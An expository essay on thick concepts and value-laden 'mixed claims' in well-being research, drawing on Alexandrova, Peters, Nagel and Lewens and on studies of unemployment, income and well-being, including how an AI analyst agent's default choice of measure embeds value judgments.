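# Thick Concepts and Mixed Claims in Health and Social Science Done by AI

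## Thick concepts and mixed claims in science

Medicine and the social sciences study many things whose names imply approval or disapproval, such as health, disease, well-being and poverty. A finding about any of them rests partly on observation and partly on a judgment about what is good for people, or about what they can fairly expect. Suppose an AI system analyses a household survey and reports that unemployment lowers well-being. This is an ordinary claim, and Uwe Peters's *Values in science* (2020) quotes a 2017 article by Voßemer and colleagues that makes it in nearly the same words. But classifying people as unemployed and assessing their well-being both depend on a value judgment.

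People count as unemployed only if they are out of work involuntarily, which excludes a pensioner or someone who lives happily off an inheritance. Somebody therefore has to decide what "involuntarily" means. Hard cases include a mother who would take a job if childcare cost less than the wage, and a welder who turned down night shifts two hours from home. Deciding whether to count them as unemployed means judging whether they had good reason to refuse the work or could have been expected to accept it. Statistical agencies count consistently by using a fixed rule, roughly that a person must be out of work, available for work and looking for it. But the rule still contains a judgment, because it excludes people who have given up looking.

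The judgment in "well-being" is easier to see, because the finding changes with it. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 people in full-time work and 348 unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Everyone rated their satisfaction with their life as a whole from 0 to 10. They also reconstructed the previous day as a diary of episodes and rated four pleasant feelings (such as "relaxed") and four unpleasant ones (such as "stressed") for each episode. An episode's net affect is its average pleasant rating minus its average unpleasant rating. The score for the whole day is the average net affect of its episodes, weighted by each episode's share of the waking day. The researchers also derived two further measures from the diaries.

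| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life as a whole (0 to 10) | 7.11 | 4.58 |
| Net affect over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of waking time in which the strongest feeling was unpleasant | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Satisfaction with each episode, averaged over the day (0 to 10) | 7.23 | 7.04 |

The gap in the first row is very large by the standards of such surveys, but none of the other gaps is statistically significant. The diaries suggest that two differences offset each other in net affect. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during most of the same activities, which on its own would have lowered their net affect by 0.45 points. But the employed spent nearly six hours a day at work, which they rated close to the bottom of all their activities. Without those hours, the unemployed had a better mix of activities, which raised their net affect by 0.46 points.

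So the claim holds in this sample if well-being is satisfaction with one's life, but the data don't support it if well-being is how one's days feel. The study is limited because it is a snapshot, covers only the long-term unemployed, and included only about 15 percent of the unemployed people whom the interviewers approached. The wider literature is just as divided. Hoang and Knabe (2019), in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, review panel studies, which follow the same people over years, and find consistent evidence that life satisfaction drops when people lose their jobs. Studies of daily feelings conflict. In Hoang and Knabe's own British data, the unemployed enjoyed their days slightly more than the employed did. Krueger and Mueller, using American data, found the unemployed sadder and in more pain over the day, but no different in how happy or stressed they felt. Hoang and Knabe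 later re-examined the American evidence and, according to the replication's entry in FORRT's online atlas, *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, concluded that the results depend critically on how one defines employment status and which measure of well-being one picks, which are the two choices that require judgment.

### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers call concepts like well-being "thick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. A thin concept, such as good, bad, right or wrong, only evaluates. If you hear that somebody did something bad, you learn that the speaker disapproves but almost nothing about what happened. A thick concept, such as selfish, cruel or courageous, both evaluates and describes. Calling an act selfish, for example, means that it was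 bad and that the person put herself ahead of others to some degree.

Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether a thick concept applies depends on how things are, and when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act. This is a useful gloss but not a strict definition, because people who believe that there are facts about goodness will say that "good" is also guided by the world.

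Poverty is an example from social science. Someone who calls a household poor describes its income or possessions and also says that something is wrong. By contrast, the Encyclopedia lists "unequal in income" as a plainly descriptive term, and one can report that two incomes differ without objecting to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, and about whether evaluations state facts at all. Readers don't have to settle these disputes to notice that "well-being" both describes and evaluates in a research paper.

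### What makes a claim mixed

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, moves from the concepts to the findings that scientists state with them. On her definition a hypothesis is mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a putative causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment about the nature of that variable.

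"Prudential" values here concern what is good for the person herself, and they matter most for well-being and probably for health. Claims about involuntary unemployment or dignity at work involve ethical and political values. Alexandrova leaves out cognitive values, such as a preference for simple theories or for theories that explain a lot, because they are everywhere in science and would make every claim mixed. The phrase "about the nature of that variable" means that the value judgment has to concern what well-being *is*, so the judgment that well-being is worth studying doesn't count.

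One of her examples of a mixed claim is that long commutes go with lower well-being. It meets the first condition because it reports a correlation. It meets the second because someone had to decide whether well-being lies in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or functioning well, and that is a decision about what is good for people.

By contrast, the claim that people with longer commutes sleep fewer minutes a night is not mixed. It too reports a correlation, but a clock can measure both variables, and nobody needs a view about the good life to define a minute of sleep. The claim would not become mixed if a car manufacturer had paid for the study or if a government used it to justify a railway. If "sleep fewer minutes" were changed to "sleep badly", however, it probably would be mixed, because someone would have to say what sleep ought to do for a person. "Employers should pay for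 commuting time" is value-laden, but it fails the first condition because it doesn't report a cause or a correlation, so it isn't a mixed claim either.

One thick variable is enough to make a claim mixed. "Living in East Saint Louis harms health" links a place to a partly evaluative outcome, while "Unemployment lowers well-being" has two thick variables. In *Value-Added Science*, a shorter essay for general readers, Alexandrova suggests that unemployment may still be an easy case, since it seems to hurt every aspect of a person's life and the finding would then hold on any account of well-being. The German and British diaries cast doubt on this.

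### How the judgment gets in

Any measure needs an operationalization, a rule that turns a concept into something researchers can record, such as a survey question, a cut-off or an index. The rule's value commitment is the judgment it presupposes about what is good or important. Alexandrova describes two ways in which researchers take on a value commitment.

In the explicit case, a researcher adopts a measure because she thinks it captures well-being better than the alternatives. Knabe and colleagues come close to this in the last row of the table above. They argued that any formula for adding up separate emotions is arbitrary, so they asked people directly how satisfied they had been during each episode. Their argument is partly technical, but it is also evaluative, because the respondent rather than the researcher now decides how much an hour of frustration counts against an hour of enjoyment.

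In the implicit case, a researcher follows an established procedure, such as collecting life-satisfaction scores because the group she joined collects them. The founders of that research programme decided that what matters is a person's own judgement of her life, and the researcher commits herself to that decision by using their questionnaire, whether or not she has thought about it. The resulting claims are mixed, as they are in the explicit case. The implicit case is probably more common, since most scientists do not re-examine the foundations of their field every time they run a survey. It also leaves less evidence in print, because a researcher who argued for a measure will often publish the argument, while one who inherited it may only cite a standard scale.

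### Other ways values enter science

Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from other ways that values play a part in science. People do science because they value knowledge. They choose topics they find important, so moral concern about joblessness may lead someone to fund a survey of the unemployed. Ethical rules limit what researchers may do to the people and animals they study. Values sometimes also lead to misconduct, as when someone fudges data to get the answer he hoped for. A study of commuting time and minutes of sleep could involve all of these without containing a mixed claim.

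Choosing between theories is more closely related to mixed claims. When the evidence fits two theories equally well, some philosophers hold that moral or political values may legitimately decide between them. This problem can arise for mixed claims too. If commuters report lower well-being, commuting may be the cause, or gloomy people may end up with long commutes. Values might influence which explanation a researcher prefers, but the standard of well-being doesn't, because it has already defined the outcome that both explanations are meant to explain.

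Inductive risk is the role that people most easily confuse with mixedness. It is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas more recently, that values properly bear on how much evidence is enough, because the two mistakes have different costs. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly weak evidence can justify acting as though it does. Decision theory gives a simple version of the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *M* the cost of missing a true hypothesis and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the hypothesis has the lower expected cost when

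*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real side effect is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for concluding that the side effect is real is a probability of 5 percent, and if the false alarm is 19 times as bad, it is 95 percent. People who weigh the harms differently can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data.

More evidence shrinks that disagreement. Once *p* reaches 99.9 percent, both of these people accept the hypothesis, and so does anyone who doesn't weigh the two possible errors far more unequally than they do. Values still determine how much evidence each person requires, but there is now enough for all of them. More evidence does not settle disagreement over a mixed claim in this way. If Knabe and colleagues had interviewed every worker and every unemployed person in Germany, with perfect honesty and no missing answers, each number in the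 table would be exact, but we still could not tell from them whether the first row or the second is the one about well-being. Even with overwhelming evidence that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, concluding that they have "lower well-being" takes a judgment about what is good for a person. Alexandrova likewise argues that mixed claims would stay value-laden even if scientists removed moral considerations from their standards of evidence.

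In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf sort the objections to value-free science in a similar way. They put inductive risk under an argument from error and mixed claims under an argument about concepts. They also point out that the two arguments can overlap. A definition may misrepresent what it is supposed to capture, and then choosing it is both a risk of error and a conceptual choice. A "poverty" measure that missed all income in kind might be an example. But a definition can be accurate about what it records and still reflect a contestable view of what matters.

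Peters doubts that mixed claims are special. He argues that a psychologist who studies life satisfaction rather than happiness has just chosen a topic. Alexandrova showed that one can choose a topic on moral grounds without producing mixed claims, but not that the values in mixed claims do anything other than guide the choice of topic. Peters describes the start of a study well, and his objection seems right if the psychologist then reports a finding about "life satisfaction". The problem arises when the report says "well-being" instead. An ordinary choice of topic determines which questions get answered, but the choice to define well-being as life satisfaction or as happiness can determine whether a given sentence is true, as it did in Germany, and readers can't tell from the sentence that anyone made a choice. Peters's remedy is to restate the finding as a conditional ("if well-being is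 life satisfaction, then..."), though he grants that scientists often fail to spell out their definitions.

### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova thinks that science should keep mixed claims, but she names two dangers in them. One is imposition, which happens when scientists build into their work a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her example is a proposal by Daniel Kahneman and other economists to measure national well-being by the balance of positive over negative emotions. Citizens might fairly object that their country's well-being also includes kindness, mutual trust, justice, or a way of life that can last. The unemployed Germans could also object, because an emotions-only measure shows no loss of well-being from their situation, yet they rated their own lives at 4.58 out of 10.

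Inattention happens when scientists present a finding without noticing or stating the value judgment it depends on. Economists often measure how much something benefits people by what they are willing to pay for it, and some treat this as true by definition and so in no need of defence. Alexandrova reports a UK Treasury economist telling a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Someone who says this mistakes a contestable view of human welfare for a fact about what a word means, and passes that view on to readers with the authority of science.

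Imposition and inattention can each occur without the other. Kahneman and his colleagues argued openly for their measure, so if they imposed a value judgment, it was hardly through inattention. A researcher might also use a definition without mentioning it, even though everyone she studies would accept it, which is inattention without imposition. Making a value judgment public therefore addresses only inattention. Alexandrova says that there are no data on whether researchers handle mixed claims more dogmatically than other claims, and her examples illustrate the two problems without showing how common they are.

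### The AI analyst

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that takes a user's data and question, plans an analysis, writes the code, fits the statistical models and reports the findings. If the instructions name a measure, the person who wrote them has taken on the value commitment, but instructions often name none. The British survey that Hoang and Knabe used contains a life-satisfaction score, a rating of how worthwhile people find what they do, and, for some respondents, a rating of how much they enjoyed each part of their day. It also records whether people call themselves unemployed, and includes answers that can be used to work out whether they meet the international definition. An agent given this file and the question "does unemployment lower well-being?" has to choose which of these columns to use. Its default definition is the one it uses when the instructions don't specify one.

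Alexandrova's implicit route fits this case well. Following a procedure that embodies a value judgment is enough to make a finding mixed, whether or not the language model has beliefs about the good life. This raises two questions. The first, which bears mainly on imposition, is which definition an AI analyst adopts by default. The second, which bears mainly on inattention, is whether readers can tell which definition it used and that a different defensible choice might have reversed its findings.

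## Whether restating a claim removes its value judgment

Peters's remedy for mixed claims, putting an "if" in front of them, goes back to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Nagel was answering critics who held that nobody can separate fact from value in the study of human affairs. Leo Strauss, for example, thought an account of a concentration camp that avoided the word "cruel" would read as bitter satire. Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, argued that they confuse two senses of "value judgment".

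### Appraising and estimating

To appraise something is to approve or disapprove of it in light of a moral or social ideal. To estimate is to judge how far a case meets a standard, whether or not one cares about the standard. ("Estimating" is Alexandrova's word; Nagel called it "characterizing".) Nagel's example is anemia. An anemic animal has fewer red blood cells than is normal for its species, which makes it less able to keep its internal temperature constant. A physiologist who concludes from the evidence that an animal is anemic has made an estimate. If she adds that anemia is a bad condition to be in, she has also appraised it.

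The appraisal depends on the estimate, but not the reverse. The physiologist can't deplore this animal's anemia unless she has first found that the animal is anemic, but she can find it anemic without any view on whether that is bad. Nagel concluded that one can in principle separate the two, even with words like "cruel" or "mercenary", which speakers usually use to do both at once. He added that physicists also do both when they call a pump inefficient or a clock inaccurate.

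The word "normal" complicates the example. Nagel grants that the normal number of cells is vague, and that it varies with an animal's age and the altitude at which it lives, but he treats this as mere imprecision. Somebody still has to decide how to make it precise. A statistician could count the lowest few percent of the species as below normal. A vet might prefer to draw the line where animals start to do badly, which requires some idea of what doing badly is. Anyone can then apply the vet's line without sharing her idea, so at that point the estimate is separate from the appraisal. But the estimate is only as neutral as the standard it uses, and Alexandrova and Peters disagree mainly about where that standard comes from.

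### The conditional claim

Alexandrova turns Nagel's distinction into a rule for researchers. Let *T* be a thick concept, *O* an operationalization of it and *C* a finding about a cause or correlation. Scientists may then investigate claims of the form

If *T* is measured as *O*, then *C*.

They may not investigate *C* without the condition. One of her examples is a 2011 article by the psychologist Gruber and colleagues. It describes how positive emotions can harm problem solving, social bonds and mental health, and concludes that happiness is not always good for well-being. The conditional version of this claim is that if well-being means functioning well in the many parts of a life, happiness can interfere with it.

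The German diary study shows what one gains by restating. "The unemployed had lower well-being" and "the unemployed did not have lower well-being" contradict each other, but the following two claims don't:

- If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, the unemployed people in the sample had less of it.
- If well-being is how one's day feels, the study found no clear difference.

Even someone who thinks that well-being is something else entirely can accept both. The restatement works by splitting the original claim into an observation about *O*, which the researchers vouch for, and the judgment that *T* is *O*, which they leave to the reader. A reader who accepts that judgment gets the original mixed claim back. (The "if" is not quite the one in logic textbooks, where a conditional with a false first half counts as true whatever comes after it. On that reading, anyone who rejected the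 definition would have to accept every finding that used it. Here "if" means something closer to "putting *O* in the place of *T*".)

Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, a paper in a student journal, argues that scientists should restate their claims but that doing so would not make science value-free. His reason for restating is practical. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it correlates with lifetime saving. If she reports only that "class" predicts saving, a colleague who thinks of class as occupation may build on a result that nobody has shown for occupation.

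Alexandrova and the Nagelians both want scientists to state the value judgments behind their measures, but they disagree about whether a scientist may endorse the definition a measure relies on. She would let a psychologist write "we take well-being to be life satisfaction, for these reasons", while a strict Nagelian would allow only a conditional claim that begins "if well-being is life satisfaction".

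### What goes after the "if"

Someone has to choose the *O* in every conditional claim. Alexandrova argues that restating a claim therefore moves the value judgment to a less suitable stage without removing it. Peters defends several ways of choosing *O* that he thinks keep the scientist's own values out.

A researcher could use whatever the community she studies means by well-being. Alexandrova objects that people within one community disagree about this, and that any way of resolving the disagreement is itself a value judgment. Peters replies that the researcher could use the majority's definition, or could note how many people accept each definition. The second suggestion is better, because the first sides with the majority. If a poll found that 60 percent of people thought of well-being as life satisfaction and 30 percent as good feelings, a report could give the findings for each definition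 along with its percentage, without relying on the researcher's own opinion. She would still have to decide whom to poll, and for a study of joblessness it might matter a good deal whether she asked the whole country or the unemployed. Holroyd similarly argues that trusting ordinary people is a value judgment, however one identifies them.

Another option is to study every definition instead of choosing one. Psychologists mostly define well-being as good feelings, life satisfaction or flourishing, so they could collect conditional claims about each. Alexandrova asks why anyone should stop at three, when other traditions have held that well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. Nobody can test them all, and picking the plausible ones takes a value judgment. Peters answers that a scientist may pick a definition simply because nobody has explored it yet, since thoroughness is a purely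 scientific value. This explains how a scientist could choose her next study, but not where the candidate definitions come from. Presumably nobody has explored whether unemployment lowers well-being defined as the number of hats a person owns, and nobody should, because hats have little to do with how well a life goes. Peters also argues, following Nagel, that choosing a definition for its importance does no harm as long as the claim remains conditional. That seems right, but it gives up on a value-free choice and relies entirely on keeping the claim conditional.

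The last option is a division of labour, in which philosophers or democratic bodies settle the definitions and scientists find the facts. Alexandrova's main complaint is that this wastes what scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to think that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happens to orphans in institutions. Scholars of divorce came to see divorce as a possible occasion for growth, and not only a loss, because they knew how people's lives went afterwards. Peters replies that people whose job is to make good value judgments should consult the scientists, since they would do that job badly if they ignored such knowledge. Consulting them would avoid the waste, but it would also make the division less sharp, because a committee that writes attachment into its definition on the psychologists' advice has left much of the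 judgment to the psychologists.

Alexandrova also objects that value choices continue after the definition is in place. Someone who defines well-being as authentic happiness needs an account of authenticity and then a way to measure it. Economists who define it as getting what one prefers have to say which preferences are "clean" enough to count. In the divorce research that Alexandrova takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a value judgment even sets the length of the study. A researcher who sees divorce only as a loss will measure shock and loneliness just after the separation, while one who thinks it may also be a transformation has a reason to follow people for years. This need not be improper. Anderson's test, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, is whether values drive the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion, and a long study can still find that divorced people stay miserable.

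Peters does not directly answer this complaint, which does the most damage to the conditional form. "If well-being is life satisfaction" does not specify how long the researchers waited before they asked. They could add more conditions, but Holroyd reports an argument by David Ludwig that there is no natural place to stop. A study of whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and those definitions will contain further disputed words. Holroyd thinks restating the central terms is still worthwhile, just as a law against burglary is worth having although burglaries continue. Nagel conceded that full restatements would often be too unwieldy for readers, and that asking scientists to state all their value assumptions "verges on being a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of them. He relied on critics with different values to find the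 rest. A researcher can put after the "if" only the judgments she has noticed, so the form protects readers best against those that are easiest to see.

### Whether defining a concept is part of science

Peters also makes a more radical argument. Even if choosing *O* takes a value judgment, science is value-laden only if that choice is part of science, and it may come before science. Helen Longino and Heather Douglas already place it at an "external" stage of research, and Peters sees no obvious reason not to move it outside research altogether, though he doesn't insist on doing so. He argues that we can't determine from facts alone where science begins, so anyone who calls science value-laden on these grounds is relying on a value judgment about what should count as science. Holroyd replies that scientists choose definitions in the course of their ordinary work and that nobody else seems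 to be doing it for them. Either way, much of this dispute is about the word "science". A reader who believes that unemployment lowers well-being depends on the definition just as much if someone chose it before the science began.

Peters also claims that the values in mixed claims only set the agenda. Alexandrova points out that a definition of well-being rules out some findings in advance. Researchers who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire can never find that someone who complains all the time is living well, and those who measure feelings can never find this of a tortured artist, however warmly she endorses her life. But this is harmless if the claim states its definition as a condition. "If well-being is life satisfaction, this man has little of it" is fair to the complainer, since he did give his life a low score. So once a claim includes its condition, Peters seems right that values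 decide only which claim to test.

Peters further argues that conditional claims prevent both inattention and imposition. They clearly help with inattention. He reasons that economists cannot impose their own notion of well-being on a country if they may not call any notion the best. Yet a statistics office could publish only "if well-being is the balance of good and bad feelings, it rose" every quarter. It would never have advocated anything, but citizens who care about justice or mutual trust would still have no figures on them. Peters considers a similar case in a footnote, where a small elite studies only an obscure theory of well-being. He grants that moral criticism of the elite would be fair but denies that their work would lack objectivity. He may be right, but then the people studied can still have a well-founded complaint even when every claim is conditional.

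### Values as evidence

Both sides in this exchange are mostly asking at what stage the value judgment enters. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, asks whether a value judgment can help support the hypothesis itself. He is arguing with Douglas, who allows values an indirect role in deciding how much evidence to require, given the risk of error (inductive risk), but not a direct role as evidence. The misery of relocating people unnecessarily is a good reason to require strong evidence that a stretch of coast will collapse, but it has no bearing on whether the coast will collapse, and treating it as evidence would be wishful thinking.

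Lewens accepts this about the coast. But he denies that ethical argument in general is a kind of wishing, because only some considerations count in an ethical case. The good a vaccine would do and the suffering of the rats are both relevant to whether a vaccine study may use them, but the researchers' boredom is not. If a mixed hypothesis has an evaluative part, such arguments could help to support it. The evidence that happiness can harm well-being would then include both data about emotions and reasons for thinking that a certain conception of well-being is right.

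He then raises a difficulty for his own argument. Public Health England at first counted any death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death, and later, in its daily reports, only deaths within 28 days of one. An official explained that the agency had chosen the first rule to avoid undercounting early in the pandemic, which is a value-based reason. But once the rule is set, "thirty people died of COVID-19 this month" is a purely descriptive statement that can be supported by counting. In cases like this Nagel's separation works, because values are needed to choose the definition but not to apply it.

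Lewens answers that choosing the definition can itself be scientific research. His example is a 2012 paper by Frankham and colleagues on which species concept conservation biologists should use. Under one concept, a species is the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can reliably tell apart from other groups. Under another, organisms belong to the same species if they can breed with one another. When farms and roads break up a habitat, small isolated populations drift apart genetically, so they may start to count as separate species under the first concept. Conservationists then have a reason not to bring in mates from outside, and the animals suffer from inbreeding. Grouping too many populations into one species carries the opposite risk, because parents adapted to very different conditions can have offspring suited to neither. Frankham and colleagues conclude that the breeding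 concept balances these risks better. They base this on genetics and, openly, on the judgment that definitions in their field should do the most for conservation.

One could object, perhaps following Peters's argument about definitions, that this is not science. Lewens notes that salaried scientists wrote the paper and a scientific journal published it. If "science" means work that uses no evaluative evidence, then the claim that values are never evidence in science is true by definition and uninformative.

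Nagel's followers can give a better reply by restating the conclusion again, as the claim that *if* the aim is to conserve as much biodiversity as possible, the breeding concept serves it better. Genetics can support this claim about means and ends without help from ethics. But the restated claim is no longer a recommendation, which is what Frankham and colleagues set out to give. The species case therefore doesn't refute the conditional form, but it does show that scientists sometimes want to endorse the aim itself, and that they can do so with arguments that others can check and criticise. If so, citing a standard scale is a weak defence of a definition of well-being, because the definition could have been supported with a real argument.

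### When the researcher is an AI analyst

Alexandrova, Peters and Lewens all write about human researchers, so applying their arguments to an AI analyst is an inference, not an experimental result. Using an AI analyst most weakens the objection that running every definition is impossible. The British survey that Hoang and Knabe used offers three possible definitions of well-being and two of unemployment, which makes six conditional claims. Four further choices with two options each would make 96. A person might need weeks to work through them, but an agent can run them all with a loop in a script. Running all the defensible combinations is called multiverse analysis.

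The list of definitions is still not neutral. The agent can only use the columns in the file, which reflect what the survey's designers thought worth asking. If the survey didn't ask about God, the agent can't test a definition of well-being as knowledge of God, however much computing it does. Someone also has to decide which columns are candidates for well-being and which are only causes of it, and health could be either. More computing also doesn't settle whose disagreement matters. An agent could attach poll results to each definition, as Peters suggests, but only if somebody has polled the right people, because the agent's guess at their answers can't replace a poll.

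The objection that value choices recur becomes more pressing when an AI agent works alone, because it makes all of them before anyone checks. If the agent adjusts for household income, its result describes the harm of unemployment apart from the lost money. Whether that is the harm the user had in mind depends partly on what makes unemployment bad. The agent's code will record the adjustment, whereas many of a human researcher's decisions go unrecorded. But a line of code that adds income to a model looks like any other line, and somebody has to recognise it as a value judgment.

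Alexandrova's main reason for keeping mixed claims is that scientists have learned about values from long acquaintance with the facts, so she trusts them to vouch for a definition. Of her reasons, this one applies least well to AI. An AI analyst has read what the divorce scholars wrote, but it is at best unclear whether that gives it the same standing. If it doesn't, the analyst wastes no knowledge of values by making only conditional claims, and the case for conditional claims is stronger for its reports than for the scholars'.

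But the user asked whether unemployment lowers well-being, and will want an answer at the top of the page. Counting results won't produce a neutral answer, because the count depends on how many questions the survey asks about each idea. In the German study, one of the four measures showed a clear gap. If the questionnaire had asked about life satisfaction in three slightly different wordings, and all three had shown the gap, the count would have been three out of six. The summary would have changed from "most measures show no effect" to "the measures are evenly split", even though the people's lives were the same. An agent can avoid counting by reporting every result with its condition, but it still has to put one first, and the user will probably repeat that one, perhaps without the condition.

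## Choosing what to count: well-being

Researchers who turn a thick concept into a measure make value judgments about what the concept consists of, where to put any cut-offs, how much weight to give each part, and how to combine different people's scores. Well-being is a good case for studying the first of these judgments because researchers openly disagree about what it is. The choice also matters outside psychology because, as Alexandrova points out, people defend measures of health and economic growth partly by arguing that these capture well-being.

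### Four conceptions and their instruments

Psychologists mostly use three conceptions of well-being. Hedonists hold that well-being is a balance of positive over negative emotions. They measure it by prompting people at random moments to record how they feel, a method called experience sampling, or with diaries like those of the unemployed Germans.

Other psychologists take well-being to be life satisfaction, so they ask people how their lives are going overall, sometimes with a single question. Another common instrument is the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their current life from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible.

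Psychologists in the flourishing tradition think that well-being is functioning well. They ask people about their competence, relationships, and sense of achievement and meaning. The answers are self-reports, as in the other two traditions, but the researchers choose which components of well-being to ask about. Someone who has never cared about achievement still gets a lower score for lacking it.

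Mainstream economists hold that people are better off the more they get what they prefer. They infer these preferences from what people choose or would pay for, and mostly don't ask people how they are doing. Development economists look at objective living conditions, and health researchers use quality-of-life scores adapted to particular diseases, sometimes multiplied by years of life.

Researchers sometimes choose among these for reasons other than what is good for people. Alexandrova says they often choose measures because they are easy to use, have good statistical properties, are customary in the field or suit personal taste. Ease of use seems to have shaped the research on income. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, notes that almost all of the many studies of income and well-being measured people's evaluations of their lives,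 which can be collected with an ordinary survey. Recording feelings as they happen was not feasible on a large scale until recently.

### Does more income raise well-being?

The best-known attempt to answer this for feelings and life evaluation together is Kahneman and Deaton's *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. Respondents placed themselves on the Cantril ladder and answered yes or no to whether they had felt various emotions during a lot of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling or laughing into a score for positive feelings, and worry and sadness into a score for "blue" feelings. They treated stress separately.

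They compared people in the top three income groups to see whether more income eventually stops helping. The table gives changes in feelings in percentage points and changes on the ladder in steps.

| Measure | From $60,000–90,000 to $90,000–120,000 | From $90,000–120,000 to over $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | +0.82 | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Worry and sadness | −1.31 | +0.13 (not significant) |
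| Stress | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Cantril ladder | +0.23 | +0.23 |

The ladder score kept rising with income, while feelings stopped improving somewhere in the $60,000–90,000 group. Kahneman and Deaton put that point at about $75,000, the middle of the group, and concluded that "high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness". For positive feelings, the difference between the top two groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, though with about 113,000 people in the comparison even a tiny difference should have been detectable.

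Killingsworth got a different answer using smartphones. His app prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments, typically three times a day for several weeks, and asked "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", which gave him 1.7 million reports. Average feeling rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so going from $20,000 to $60,000 went with the same rise in feeling as going from $60,000 to $180,000. The slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it, with no sign of a plateau.

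Kahneman and Killingsworth, without Deaton, then worked through their disagreement with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the result as *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They suspected that the plateau was real but confined to an unhappy minority, and looked for it in the smartphone data. They ranked people within each income group from least to most happy, then compared people at the same point in the ranking across income groups.

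At the 15th percentile, where 15 percent of people are less happy, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They chose $100,000 as the dividing line to allow for inflation and the app's income bands. At the 35th percentile the slope barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Nobody had predicted this, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The average had looked like a straight line because the plateau among the least happy and the acceleration among the happiest offset each other.

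All of these correlations are small. Median happiness at an income of $250,000 was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000. The question in this heading is about cause, but the three studies compare different people at one time, so they don't show that a pay rise would make anyone happier.

### Separating the conception from the instrument and the statistics

Kahneman and Deaton's instruments may explain part of the gap between the ladder and the feelings in the Gallup survey. The same people gave both sets of answers, which makes the gap look like an effect of the conception of well-being, but the ladder has eleven steps, while a question about feelings has two possible answers. Somebody who was happy, enjoyed herself and laughed a lot yesterday gets a perfect score for positive feelings, so a richer person who had an even better day can't score higher. In the highest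 income groups, the average positive score was already 89 percent of the maximum.

Killingsworth's study removes most of this problem. He also asked about 17,000 of his participants to rate their life satisfaction on the same kind of continuous scale he used for feelings, and neither measure levelled off. Income still correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09). Squared, these figures mean that income accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in life satisfaction and under 1 percent of the variation in feelings. Random error probably doesn't explain the gap. Killingsworth averaged dozens of reports of feeling for each person but usually only one or two of life satisfaction, which should have weakened the correlation with life satisfaction.

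So the conception of well-being changes how strongly income and well-being are correlated, but the plateau in average feelings seems to have come largely from the yes-or-no questions. The comparison is imperfect because Killingsworth's participants were employed volunteers with a median age of 33, and they reported current feelings instead of remembered ones. But Killingsworth and colleagues accept the explanation. They compare the Gallup questions to a test of mental functioning that nearly every healthy person passes, which measures the severity of dementia but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. The Gallup questions likewise measured unhappiness, though Kahneman and Deaton had labelled the result happiness.

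The choice of statistic also affected the result. Averaging people's reports gives the straight line, and breaking the same reports down by percentile shows the plateau among the least happy. Choosing between these statistics again involves values. A reader who thinks that relieving misery matters most has a reason to look at the 15th percentile, where income above $100,000 seems to make little difference, while a reader who wants the highest possible total will look at the average.

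Other studies disagree about how much of the contrast between feelings and life evaluation remains with better measurement. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* compares several sets of questions about feelings and reports that income is strongly related to evaluations of life but hardly at all to feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* covers 33 European countries and uses graded questions about several emotions instead of yes-or-no ones. It reports that national income is related to both feelings and life satisfaction, and suggests that poor measurement may partly explain the weak results for feelings in earlier work. Both results can be right, because differences between individuals in a country need not match differences between countries.

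The choice of conception matters more clearly when researchers ask which influences on well-being are largest. Kahneman and Deaton expressed each influence as a multiple of the effect of high income. They defined high income as at least $4,000 a month, which works out at roughly a fourfold difference in income. For positive feelings, a headache was 4.5 times as important as high income, and spending the day alone was 7 times as important. On the ladder, both mattered less than high income. A college degree had about half the effect of high income on the ladder and almost no effect on positive feelings. Some of this is again due to the instruments, because people reported their headaches, time alone and feelings for the same day. But that doesn't explain the result for a college degree, which isn't tied to a particular day. A government that wanted to raise well-being could reasonably invest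 in pain relief and company for lonely people if well-being means positive feelings, or in education and incomes if it means how people rate their lives.

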